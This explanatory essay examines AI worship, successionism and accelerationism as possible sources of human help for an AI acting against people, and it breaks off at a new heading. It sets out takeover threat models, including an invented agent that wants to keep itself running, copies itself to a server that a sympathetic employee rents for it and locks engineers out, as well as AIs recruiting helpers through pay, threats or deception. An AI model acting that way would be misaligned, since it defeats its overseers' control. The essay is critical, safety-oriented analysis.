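# Religious and ideological movements that might support an AI system against humans

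## Who might side with an AI system against other people, and why would it matter?

Some people worship artificial intelligence. Others think that AI should take humanity's place, or that nobody should slow its advance. These beliefs matter to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because an AI system that came to act against humans might need human help. People who thought its cause was right might knowingly provide that help. No movement, religious or secular, is known to have helped an AI system take power. The beliefs and a few organizations exist, but any claim about what believers might do if such a system appeared is inference.

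An AI system has no body, and the law treats it as software or property, so it cannot sign a lease. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems bent on defeating humanity would first need somewhere to run that humans could not switch off, and that human allies could rent the servers and buy the property. The authorities would find the site hard to detect because it would officially belong to a person. Karnofsky offers this as speculation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly but more briefly suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI systems could manipulate large numbers of people into doing physical work, or simply pay them.

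If an AI system can get enough help by paying or manipulating people, it has little need for believers. Believers matter to the extent that they would do things that hired or deceived people would not, such as continuing to help after learning the truth.

### Between misalignment and misuse

Safety researchers commonly sort harms by who intended them. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), distinguishes the two by their adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes them by who or what is primarily responsible, and adds that in misuse the system may work exactly as its designers intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*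 (2026) treats misuse as a kind of amplification, in which the user supplies the harmful objective and what the user can accomplish depends on the user's ability, the AI's ability and the outside access available to them.

An invented case shows the gap the two categories leave. A freight company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to plan its routes. Its training accidentally gave it the goal of keeping itself running, and it is looking for a machine outside the company where a copy could survive the next update. Marta, a dispatcher, reads the agent's logs and understands what it is doing. She believes AI minds deserve to outlast human ones, so she rents a server in her own name and gives the agent the password. The copy then locks the company's engineers out of their own network.

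Marta has not misused the agent in the ordinary sense, since she gave it no harmful instruction and it is not her tool. The term "misalignment" fits the agent but leaves out Marta, without whom the copy would have had nowhere to run. Here the AI system supplies the objective and the person extends its reach, which reverses the usual amplification.

The gap affects how well defenses work. To keep people from getting dangerous help from a model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, vet users and watch for suspicious prompts. These defenses don't apply to Marta, because she asks the model for nothing. Against misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting what it can reach. Those measures might well catch the agent's copying, but they are weaker when a human insider is helping it. Shah and colleagues do anticipate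 mixed cases, such as a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They expect defenses against misuse and misalignment to remain useful in such cases, and leave open whether the combination needs defenses of its own.

A believer could also start the conflict. If Marta had ordered an obedient system to escape human control, that would be misuse, because the goal would be hers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists motives a person might have for giving such an order: malice, a belief that less human control over AI is desirable, or ethical objections to restricting AI systems, which may become more common as people grow attached to them. The report describes it as very uncertain how common these motives are and how likely anyone who held them would be to succeed. Better alignment would not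 obviously help, because a system that reliably obeys its users will also obey a successionist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

### Four kinds of helper

People who might help an AI system against other people differ in what they know and why they act. For example, when someone rents a server on which an AI system will run beyond its developers' control, the hosting company sees the same order and payment whatever that person's knowledge or motive.

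| Kind of helper | What the person knows | Why the person acts | Renting the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | That they are helping an AI system against other humans | They believe it is right | Marta thinks the AI system ought to outlast its makers |
| Paid | The same | Money or another reward | A contractor understands the plan and wants a cut of the system's trading profits |
| Coerced | The same | A threat | An engineer gives in when the system threatens to publish private messages |
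| Unwitting | Not what they are helping, or not that it is an AI | Any ordinary reason, often wages | A freelancer sets up what looks like hosting for a small firm's website |

Karnofsky's list of recruiting methods fits this scheme fairly well. Deception produces unwitting helpers and threats produce coerced ones. A sincere promise that the AI systems will treat their allies better once in charge is a reward, so it produces paid helpers. Manipulation could produce any of the four types, including committed helpers. But a committed helper may not need recruiting. Marta, for example, acted before the agent asked her for anything.

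Helpers have to be sorted by whether they know they are helping an AI system before they are sorted by motive, because many unwitting helpers would also be earning money. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job listings on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could pay people for tasks, including physical ones. The median price across the marketplace was $25 per worker. Ninety-nine of the listings came through software connections rather than the website. The label for the type of poster read "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 of these, so workers had no reliable way to tell who or what was employing them. A person can also post through a software connection, and the paper could not rule out a human operator behind the listings that looked autonomous. Its data show how cheaply an AI system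 could buy unwitting help, but not that a misaligned system has done so.

A worker may know that the client is an AI agent and still not know what the job is for. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an agent that divides a terrorist attack into errands: one person buys fertilizer, another buys a backpack, and others rent storage, look up the location of a sporting event and buy tickets to it. Each errand is legal, and someone who does only one learns nothing of the plan. English criminal law calls such a person an "innocent agent". But Krook notes that a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may legally count as having a guilty mind.

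People can also move from one kind to another. The freelancer who discovers what the "small firm" really is but keeps the server running for the fee has become a paid helper. Motives can be mixed too. Marta might accept money for something she would have done anyway, so a reasonable way to classify her is to ask whether she would still act if the payment stopped.

### Five attitudes that are easy to confuse

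Using AI heavily doesn't imply any particular view about its future. Some of the strongest engineers Amodei has met now let AI systems do almost all their coding, which is evidence that the systems code well, but not that the engineers would side with them against other people.

Concern for AI welfare, the view that AI systems may have interests people ought to respect, is compatible with opposition to an AI takeover. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 essay on why such ideologies might spread, condemns the replacement of humanity as a false and dangerous ideal, but also rejects flat denials that AI systems could matter morally. Karnofsky allows that AI systems may deserve rights and would like a compromise that respects them. He expects an AI victory to produce a world run on whatever goals the AI systems happen to have, possibly with no place for anything humans value. Still, concern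 for AI welfare can lead to action, as the international report suggests when it mentions people who might remove restrictions for ethical reasons.

A third attitude is wanting faster progress, as in effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began in 2022. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which is critical of e/acc, describes it as promoting fast, unconstrained technological development to solve global problems. On its face, that aim is about human problems. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in May 2026 that the company wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them." Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, interprets this as an effort to calm a public unnerved by layoffs. The statement is weak evidence of anyone's private convictions. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really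 believe*, a summary of an interview with the writer, some builders want to influence the outcome for the better and some want a financial stake in it. A smaller group holds what Sun calls "successionist-lite" views, meaning they are indifferent to a future in which AIs run things, or even prefer it.

Accepting human replacement goes further than any of these, but a person can hold that view without acting on it. Someone may expect AI to succeed humanity over centuries, by consent, and still oppose anyone who tried to hurry the process by force.

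Only people with the fifth attitude, willingness to act against other people, are committed helpers. Someone can have it without the fourth, since a worshipper might help an AI system seize power believing that it would look after humanity well. Counting heavy users, campaigners for AI welfare, or accelerationists would therefore be the wrong way to estimate the number of potential helpers.

### Where commitment could come from

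Worshippers treat an AI system as a god, or believe they owe it the obedience they would owe a god. Successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. The Vox podcast The Gray Area describes successionism as a growing movement. Accelerationists want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible, and some argue from physics that the universe favors whatever spreads and captures energy most effectively.

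An AI system might also create the religion or ideology that its supporters follow. Amodei asks whether powerful AIs could "invent some new religion and convert millions of people to it." He raises this as one of several strange possibilities and offers no evidence that it is happening.

Conversion on that scale could cost humanity its control over AI without any attack. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to "set and get goals." A person, a company or humanity as a whole is in control if it can choose goals that are attainable, and not certain to come about anyway, and then reliably achieve them. This takes four things:

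- the ability to set goals and revise them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the whole and the goals of its parts.

On this account people can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

Successionism falls under the first of these requirements. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity has largely set its own goals, even when people believed the goals came from God. They see ideas of AI succession gaining momentum and mention Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found an AI religion. They think an ideology of handing goal-setting to AI systems may soon gain traction. They add that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it. The AI systems would not have to malfunction in this scenario,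 because they could be doing exactly what people asked by deciding humanity's goals. The evidence for this forecast is thin, consisting mostly of press coverage of one church and of a current of opinion, with no count of adherents.

As a remedy, Chin and colleagues propose that humanity change its goals gradually, with time to check that the new ones benefit people. They think this often happened when religions spread. Their main example is the growth of Christianity in third-century Rome, which they attribute to Christians caring for the sick during the Plague of Cyprian while others left victims to die. For the same reason, they suggest that the slow pace of the United Nations and treaty-making may be an advantage.

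Slow deliberation is a sensible answer to a movement that seeks humanity's consent, but it does little about Marta, who consults nobody. Her case belongs under the fourth requirement, agreement between the whole and its parts, because humanity could keep all its institutions for choosing goals and still be vulnerable to a few people who no longer share those goals.

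## What was Way of the Future, and who else has treated AI as divine?

Way of the Future was a religious nonprofit that Anthony Levandowski, then a self-driving-car engineer at Google, founded in 2015 to promote the worship of a god based on artificial intelligence. It is the usual example of an AI church. It had officers, money and a doctrine, but there is little evidence that it ever had worshippers. Of the other groups that treat AI as sacred, the two most visibly active are an art collective and a group of software agents. None of these groups is known to have members prepared to act for an AI system against other people.

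### From the 2015 filing to the 2023 relaunch

Levandowski registered the church quietly, and the press did not notice until Wired found the California filing two years later, in September 2017. At the time, Google's self-driving company Waymo was suing Uber over trade secrets it accused Levandowski of taking. Solon's Guardian article *Deus ex machina* (2017) quoted the church's mission, which was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to better society through understanding and worshipping it. "Realization" is ambiguous, according to an essay in the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina*, because it could mean discovering a god that already exists or building one. Levandowski's filings with the US tax authority favor the second reading, since they describe a Godhead "developed through computer hardware and software."

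The church was small, according to its tax returns. Siviq, a site that publishes data from nonprofits' returns, has the one for 2015. The church's accountant did not sign it until October 30, 2017, about a month after Wired's discovery. It lists three unpaid officers: Levandowski as "dean" for five hours a week, and a secretary and a treasurer for three hours each. The church reported no income, assets or charitable activities for 2015. In 2019 its income was one dollar, and it held $175,172.

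Levandowski began closing the church in June 2020, according to TechRecipe. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* reported that it formally dissolved at the end of that year, though some accounts give February 2021, when the news came out. Its entire $175,172 went to the legal defense fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organization. Levandowski said the Black Lives Matter movement had made him want to do something with a more immediate effect, and that he still supported the church's mission, according to Futurism's *True Believer*. In the meantime, a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google, and Donald Trump pardoned him.

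In November 2023 Levandowski told Bloomberg that he was restarting the church under the same name. Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* quotes his claim that "a couple thousand people" were coming together to build a spiritual connection between humans and AI.

No public evidence shows that the church is active in 2026. Siviq lists no tax return after the one for 2020, but this is weak evidence of inactivity because a relaunched church could use a different legal entity or none at all. No services, publications or named members of the relaunched church are publicly known either.

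### A peaceful transfer of control

Levandowski explained the doctrine in a three-hour interview, which Wired published in November 2017. He said that machines smarter than humans are "guaranteed to happen", and that "god" was the best word for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, though he did not mean a god that causes lightning or hurricanes. He argued that humans run the planet because they are better than other animals at making tools and applying rules, so a much more intelligent being would take control from them. He called this transfer the "Transition."

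Levandowski thought people could still influence how the AI would treat them once it was in charge. Gizmodo quotes him asking, "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" He explained that people look after pets, but not an animal that bites and barks at them. He thought that chaining the machine would fail because it would be stronger than any chain, and he compared it to a difficult child, whom parents should encourage rather than lock up. Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church* reports that he hoped it would see humans as "beloved elders" and conclude that "Humans should still have rights, even though I'm in charge."

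Levandowski also wanted the machine to know who had helped it. TechRecipe's summary of the interview mentions this wish alongside a peaceful transition of control, and EnterpriseAM similarly explains the worship as a way to win the machine's favor. Someone who serves a future AI system only to be remembered kindly is acting more from self-interest than from commitment.

Roko's Basilisk is a harsher version of the idea, with no church behind it. In this thought experiment, which a user posted on the internet forum LessWrong, a future superintelligence that wants to benefit everyone tortures those who failed to help create it, to give people in the present a reason to hurry. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, considers it more influential than Way of the Future. His *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* recounts that LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky,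 banned discussion of it and said that it had caused some readers psychological damage. A person who acted on the Basilisk would be a coerced helper, although the machine making the threat does not exist.

Gizmodo raised two objections to Levandowski's reasoning. The first was that nobody worships a difficult child, and a good parent sets boundaries as well as giving encouragement. The second was that people might prefer to be neither pets nor livestock, and Levandowski gave no good reason to think it was already too late for that. The comparison with a child is also weak because children respond to affection as a result of how humans develop, and an AI system might have goals that past worship did not affect.

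Levandowski expected humans to lose control of the planet and thought they should accept it, but he wanted them to survive with rights. Even taken at face value, his doctrine is not a call to help an AI system attack people.

By 2023 his emphasis had moved, and Gizmodo found the new message "a little less mystical." He still described AI as something that could "see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and guide people as a god would. But Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) reported that the church was now a "mechanism" for people to understand AI and shape public discussion of it. He asked how someone in rural America would relate to the technology and what it would mean for their job. According to CathNews' *Former Google engineer’s AI church* (2023), he wanted more people to have a say in how AI is used.

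The 2017 and 2023 versions are compatible if people are meant to have their say before the machine takes charge. They would still recruit differently, because the 2017 version involves preparing for a new ruler, while much of the 2023 version would suit a civic education project.

### Was there ever a congregation?

In 2017 Levandowski planned a gospel called "The Manual", public worship ceremonies, workshops and probably a physical place of worship. According to Futurism, the first church closed without having had a location, rituals or gatherings. The church's financial accounts also suggest this, since an active congregation would normally bring in more than a dollar a year. The accounts do not show who supplied the $175,172.

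The only membership figure comes from the founder, Levandowski, who spoke of a "couple thousand people" in 2023. He might have been counting worshippers, or people who had signed up for news. Outsiders who might have checked got no answers from the first church. It did not respond to the Guardian's questions in 2017, and Levandowski did not reply to Epstein's repeated attempts to reach him between 2018 and 2021.

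The church did so little that commentators have disagreed about its purpose. The Aquila Report lists the possibilities as a prank, a scam, a tax dodge or a genuine hope for an AI god. Levandowski told Wired that it was not a prank and that he would take no salary. He said he chose a church over a company or a think tank because the idea had to spread before the technology did, and a church could spread it. The reason he gave in 2023 was that AI will meet many of the expectations people bring to religion, according to DailyAI's *Levandowski relaunches his “Way of the Future” AI church* (2023).

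Gizmodo suspected that the church was a bid for publicity. The church kept Levandowski's name attached to AI while he refused to discuss the lawsuit, and it might have offered him a way back into the field without an employer. The dates only partly support this suspicion. Levandowski registered the church in 2015 and then kept quiet about it for two years, which someone seeking attention would be unlikely to do. But the late tax return and the interview both came after the press had found the filing.

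A former colleague, whom Wired did not name, recalled Levandowski talking about robots taking over the world "in a military sense", with himself in control of them. This is a single anonymous recollection, but if it is accurate, he was imagining a person ruling through machines, which would be misuse of AI and the opposite of worshipping it.

The claims that Way of the Future was a scam or a tax dodge fit the records poorly, given its unpaid officers, the modest sum involved and where the money ended up. Most likely, Levandowski sincerely expected AI to become something like a god but never built much of an organization around that belief. He may also have wanted publicity, especially after 2017.

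### Theta Noir, the Turing Church and Mormon transhumanists

Theta Noir has been more active. It calls itself a "visionary collective" of artists, programmers and researchers, and it awaits MENA, a future AI that it expects to be benevolent and all-powerful and to end inequality. By 2023 it had launched an alternate reality game, a story that players piece together across several media, with an operating manual full of encrypted messages, according to *Theta Noir* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The group denies being a cult and says it has no hierarchy, the Turkish site YZTD reports. A press report that Ingram reproduces says the group had no big backers but planned churches or temples where members could celebrate AI.

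MENA is plainly a god, though a future one. The group told the Italian magazine MOW that MENA would be a superorganism made of code, connecting all forms of life. It believes that Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit thinker, foresaw this when he wrote of a coming cosmic consciousness. Present-day AI has a lesser role, closer to a prophet's. Coyne (2026), in *AI nature cult*, thinks the group expects AI to reveal the hidden intelligence of fungi, trees and ecosystems, and notes that the group offers no theory of how this would work.

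Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, interviewed Mika Johnson, one of Theta Noir's founders. In the interview, which Coyne draws on, Johnson rejected the wish to live on without a body and described a person as a partnership with their own bacteria. Theta Noir is therefore unlikely to support successionism, since its god is supposed to join living things together rather than replace them.

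Nobody has published a count of the people involved. People can play the game without believing in its god, which makes it hard to tell religious devotion from art. Coyne also quotes ChatGPT output that describes Theta Noir as more a performance of an AI religion than an established one, but this is not evidence about the members.

Even less is documented about the Turing Church. In *The future of the religious past* (The Immanent Frame, 2026), the sociologist Stef Aupers groups it with the Spiralists, chatbot users devoted to a mystical persona. Aupers calls both loosely organized cults trying to awaken a divine consciousness in AI, but gives no membership figures and describes no meetings for either.

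Mormon transhumanists, who combine their church's teaching with the hope of transforming humanity through technology, treat AI more as a tool. Their leading theologian, Lincoln Cannon, told Epstein that in his mind the resurrection of the dead and the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence, were "the same thing." Cannon sees technology as a way to fulfill a much older promise. He distinguished himself from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who, Cannon said, "would say God doesn't exist . . . yet."

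### The religion of the lobsters

In Crustafarianism, AI systems are the believers. It appeared on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened at the end of January 2026, where humans were supposed only to watch. ForkLog reported that within a day or so, an X user announced that their agent had designed a whole faith overnight and gathered 43 "prophets". On Moltbook, an agent called RenBot took the title "Shellbreaker" and described the religion as a "practical myth."

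The theology concerns memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent may lose whatever falls outside it. Crustafarians compare this to a lobster outgrowing its shell. They believe an agent should "molt" by shedding stale information and keeping what is essential, and so achieve a kind of digital immortality. The religion has five tenets, three rituals, 32 verses and a scripture, which Fortune (2026) calls "The Book of Molt." Its converts and prophets are the agents, and its nearest thing to a god is "The Claw", which is said to have reached out of the abyss and taught molting.

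The church claimed 1,061 adherents on its website, according to New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism*. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of 27,269 Moltbook agents, found only 153 posts and 51 subscribers in the forum, which was the most notable of 50 forums related to religion.

Humans probably played a large part in creating Crustafarianism. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of agents' posts to separate agents running on their own from those that people were prompting. Of six phenomena that went viral on the site, none began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Crustafarianism began with one whose irregular posting suggested that a person was prompting it. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread themselves between agents, attributes most Crustafarian posts to a single agent. Other agents contributed,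 and a little of their activity continued after that agent slowed down. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) leaves open whether the site's religious language came from people's prompts, from agents influencing each other, or from both.

One Crustafarian post asked agents to carry the "Clawspel" to Discord, Slack and "your human's social networks." *Mind Viruses* acknowledges that people interested in the website may have contributed to the spread, but concludes that probably no self-spreading idea succeeded on Moltbook. The episode is therefore weak evidence for the scenario Amodei asks about, in which an AI system invents a religion and converts millions. It does show that a scripture, a website and a missionary appeal now take very little time to make. The wider site was not hostile to humans, despite some notorious posts about overthrowing humanity. *Agents in the Wild* classed 9.92% of posts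 as pro-human and 0.47% as anti-human.

### Do these count as religions?

Whether Way of the Future was a religion depends on whether a religion needs shared practice. In *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past*, published by the European Academy of Religion and Society, R. Anthony Buck tests Levandowski's church against a scholarly definition of religions as social forms that use practices, symbols and beliefs to orient people to a higher reality. Buck finds no rituals, no embodied community, no moral framework for everyday life and no eternal hope. Believers could not pray to their god because it did not exist yet. At best, they could help to produce it and try to make it kind. Buck doubts that such a religion could become popular or last, though he expects others to try.

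Crustafarianism does surprisingly well on a test of this kind. New Humanist credits it with beliefs, rituals and an account of ultimate purpose, and notes that some religions have no god. However, it finds no real moral code and doubts that agents have the inner life that spirituality seems to require. This matters for a proposal by Geraci, a scholar of religion at Knox College, that having religion would help to identify general intelligence in a machine. Moltbook illustrates a difficulty with applying the proposal, because a model trained on human writing can produce scripture on request.

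Singler classes Theta Noir as a new religious movement, sociologists' neutral term for a recently founded religious group. She has noticed that AI enthusiasts talk of prophets, salvation and apocalypse while laughing at the idea that religion could teach them anything. In an interview with Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, she attributes this partly to a fear of doing the "things" of religion, such as prayers and icons. Her explanation would fit Way of the Future, which had a theology but held no services.

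Aupers goes furthest. He concedes that the evidence for AI religion is "overly anecdotal" and that AI religion lacks institutions, doctrines and a long tradition, but he thinks the concepts used to define religion are as much at fault as the groups. He prefers to revive an old concept, animism, the belief that spirits inhabit the material world. In 2001 he spent four months in Silicon Valley and interviewed about 40 people who worked on advanced computing. Programmers told him that complex software felt alive and beyond their control, and he thinks that technology nobody fully understands now inspires the awe that nature once did.

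Aupers's definition covers far more people than Buck's, including many who would never join a church, but it describes a weaker tie to AI. One software designer told Aupers that AIs "will be our spirits" and said of dealing with spirits, "You make bargains." People who bargain with a spirit have their own interests to protect and may not want it to rule.

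## What do successionists believe, and do their arguments hold?

The best-known successionists are computer scientists and entrepreneurs, and they rely more on argument than on revelation. Their main arguments are that AI will replace humanity whatever anyone does, that the successor would be worth more than humans are, and that preferring humans is a prejudice. Each argument needs a further premise, which is usually harder to believe than the stated ones.

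### From "mind children" to a worthy successor

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its modern form in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to surpass humans and carry on human culture without them. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the claim that human genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, had "finally outsmarted themselves" by giving rise to these machines. Moravec was cheerful about this because he regarded the machines as humanity's offspring. In *Robot* (1999), he imagined people living in comfortable retirement on taxes from robot-run companies, and advised humanity to "bow out when we can no longer contribute." He also thought people might move their minds into machines, so some of the successors could be former humans.

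Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains in Japan and China, expected a much less peaceful transition. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. "Cosmists" would want to build them even at the risk of human extinction, and "Terrans" would be ready to kill to prevent it. He thought the war could come late in this century and cause billions of deaths. In his scenario people fight each other before any artilect exists, so no artilect would have prompted the Cosmists to fight. His forecast is the most explicit prediction that belief in succession could set humans against each other, but he reached it by reasoning about what people would do when the stakes were that high, and no such factions have formed.

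An argument between Google's cofounder Larry Page and Elon Musk made the idea famous. The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) repeats a press account of Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, where Page accused Musk of being a "specieist", someone who prefers humans to the digital life of the future. Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two argue, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds go free. Page has not published a defense of this view, so readers have to assess it from other people's accounts.

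Musk's position has become less clear. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader." A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took Musk to be endorsing the replacement of humans. Musk did not say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards.

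Richard Sutton has made the case in public more often than anyone else with his scientific standing. He teaches at the University of Alberta and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. His early slides borrow Moravec's charts of growing computer power, give a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, and describe a shift from an "Age of Replicators" to an "Age of Design". He later said in Shanghai that AI was the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The abstract of his February 2026 talk in Los Angeles, *The future of AI*, concludes that people should embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure."

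Daniel Faggella, who runs the market research company Emerj, is more selective. He coined the term "worthy successor" for an AI so valuable that humans should want it to inherit the future. On his podcast, he asks researchers what such an AI would be like. Richard Ngo, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is the guest on the episode *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*. Guests on the podcast are not necessarily successionists.

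### What reporters found

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an essay by David A. Price about technologists he called "Cheerful Apocalyptics". His main source was Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft. Lanier told Price that they are few but very influential. He had heard them describe loyalty to humans as a kind of mind virus that makes people favor their own kind when they should get out of the way. This is one person's account of private conversations, and Lanier named none of the speakers. He is also a longstanding critic of the industry's attitudes to AI. But he has worked among these people for decades, and Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has also estimated from conversations in the field that such views are uncommon but not negligible.

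When Price asked Sutton about AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He thought it would be OK for humans to disappear if they really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

Seven months later, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel reported on a symposium in New York. Her article opens with a protest from Brad Carson, a former member of Congress: "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" The subtitle is a call to create a new humanism before the successionists win. People can evidently take an interest in these ideas in order to fight them, so discussing succession does not make someone a supporter.

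Samuel defines successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir. In her account, they object to restraining AI, and even to aligning it with human values, and they would hand over the world to it even if that meant human extinction. The definition fits some of the people above better than others. It fits Moravec less well, for example, because he wanted humans to enjoy a pension.

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, objects to the label because many technologists want posthumans to replace biological humans but reject AI successors. They want an AI that serves them, so that they can become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres considers this goal as dangerous to everyone else as AI succession. But these technologists would be poor recruits for a misaligned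 AI, because a system with its own goals would spoil their plans.

A related dispute concerns "handoverism", which Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Amodei rejected the idea in late November 2026, but Williams argues that Amodei's earlier writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders contradict this rejection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, is more charitable. He thinks most AI companies know how unwelcome a handover would be but have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. Successionists and handoverists overlap but are not the same group, since a person can favor a handover because they expect humans to live better under it, without accepting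 that humans should disappear.

### The argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton gave the fullest version of his argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It runs as follows:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
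4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.
5. Therefore, succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

Patel accepted all of this, but parts of it are open to dispute. The lack of a world government makes it hard to stop a technology, but countries that agreed on little else managed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. An agreement on AI would be harder to reach because AI is worth far more money and has military uses, but it may still be possible. The link between intelligence and power is also looser than Sutton suggests. It seems strong when comparing humans with other animals but fairly weak among humans, since the cleverest people do not run most countries. A superintelligent system's advantage over humans might resemble our advantage over other animals, but how quickly it gained power would depend partly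 on what people connected it to.

The conclusion would also be true if the most powerful beings of the future were humans with AI implants, which many people who dread extinction could accept. Alexander thinks this outcome is unlikely, and he compares it with chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects that by the time anyone can merge a brain with an AI, the combination will be weaker than the AI by itself.

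Suppose Sutton is right anyway. He has then made a forecast, and a forecast gives nobody a reason for pride. To get from "this will happen" to "people should embrace this", he needs another premise, such as:

6. People should welcome whatever is inevitable.

Hardly anyone believes that other inevitable things should be welcomed. Everyone will die, but people still see doctors, and few would think better of a doctor who embraced a patient's death with a sense of adventure. A weaker premise, that there is no point in resisting what nobody can change, is more plausible, but it justifies only resignation, and only about the parts of the future that really are fixed. *Handing over humanity* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who seems to hold this position. He could see no alternative to permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, but he said this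 was "not my preferred outcome." There is nothing inconsistent in accepting Sutton's forecast, as he did, without sharing Sutton's enthusiasm.

Patel similarly suggested that someone in Russia in the 1900s might have been sick of the tsar but would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution it would be before joining it. Sutton agreed that succession could go well or badly. He answered that humanity's record is poor, that people should not feel entitled to the future just because they were here first, and that anyone who insists on one particular future will end up in conflict with people who want another. He also agreed that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people."

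This last concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If succession has to be voluntary, people must be able to refuse it, and if enough of them can refuse, it is not inevitable. Sutton could answer that each person may decline to take part while civilization moves on. People had that sort of choice about the Industrial Revolution. A weaver could keep using a handloom but could not preserve the market for handwoven cloth. Most people would not call that a free choice if it were about who governs the planet.

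His politics make the problem worse. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he said at the National University of Singapore that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and he recommends decentralized cooperation among humans and AIs. He therefore wants to preserve the lack of central authority that he argues makes succession unstoppable. There are good reasons to fear centralized control, and many opponents of successionism share them. But those reasons concern how people should govern, and he cannot treat the lack of central authority as a neutral fact while advising people not to create one.

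Sutton's second argument also moves from facts to a value judgment. He asks people to "take the point of view of the universe" and describes four great stages in its history. Dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He says living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can change it. He thinks people should be proud of having brought about this transition.

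It may well be a great transition, but "great" here means that a lot changes, not that the change is good. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs also began a new stage. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death, the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the underlying idea that the universe has a point of view. He thought that humans matter to humans, and that there is no higher scale on which they matter more or less.

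A successionist can reply that the phrase is only a figure of speech for impartiality. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used it to mean that one person's good counts for no more than another's. This is a fair answer to Williams, but it does not establish Sutton's conclusion. An impartial judge would still count everything humans stood to lose and would approve of succession only if the gains were larger, so the case now depends on how much the successor is worth.

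### The argument from greater value

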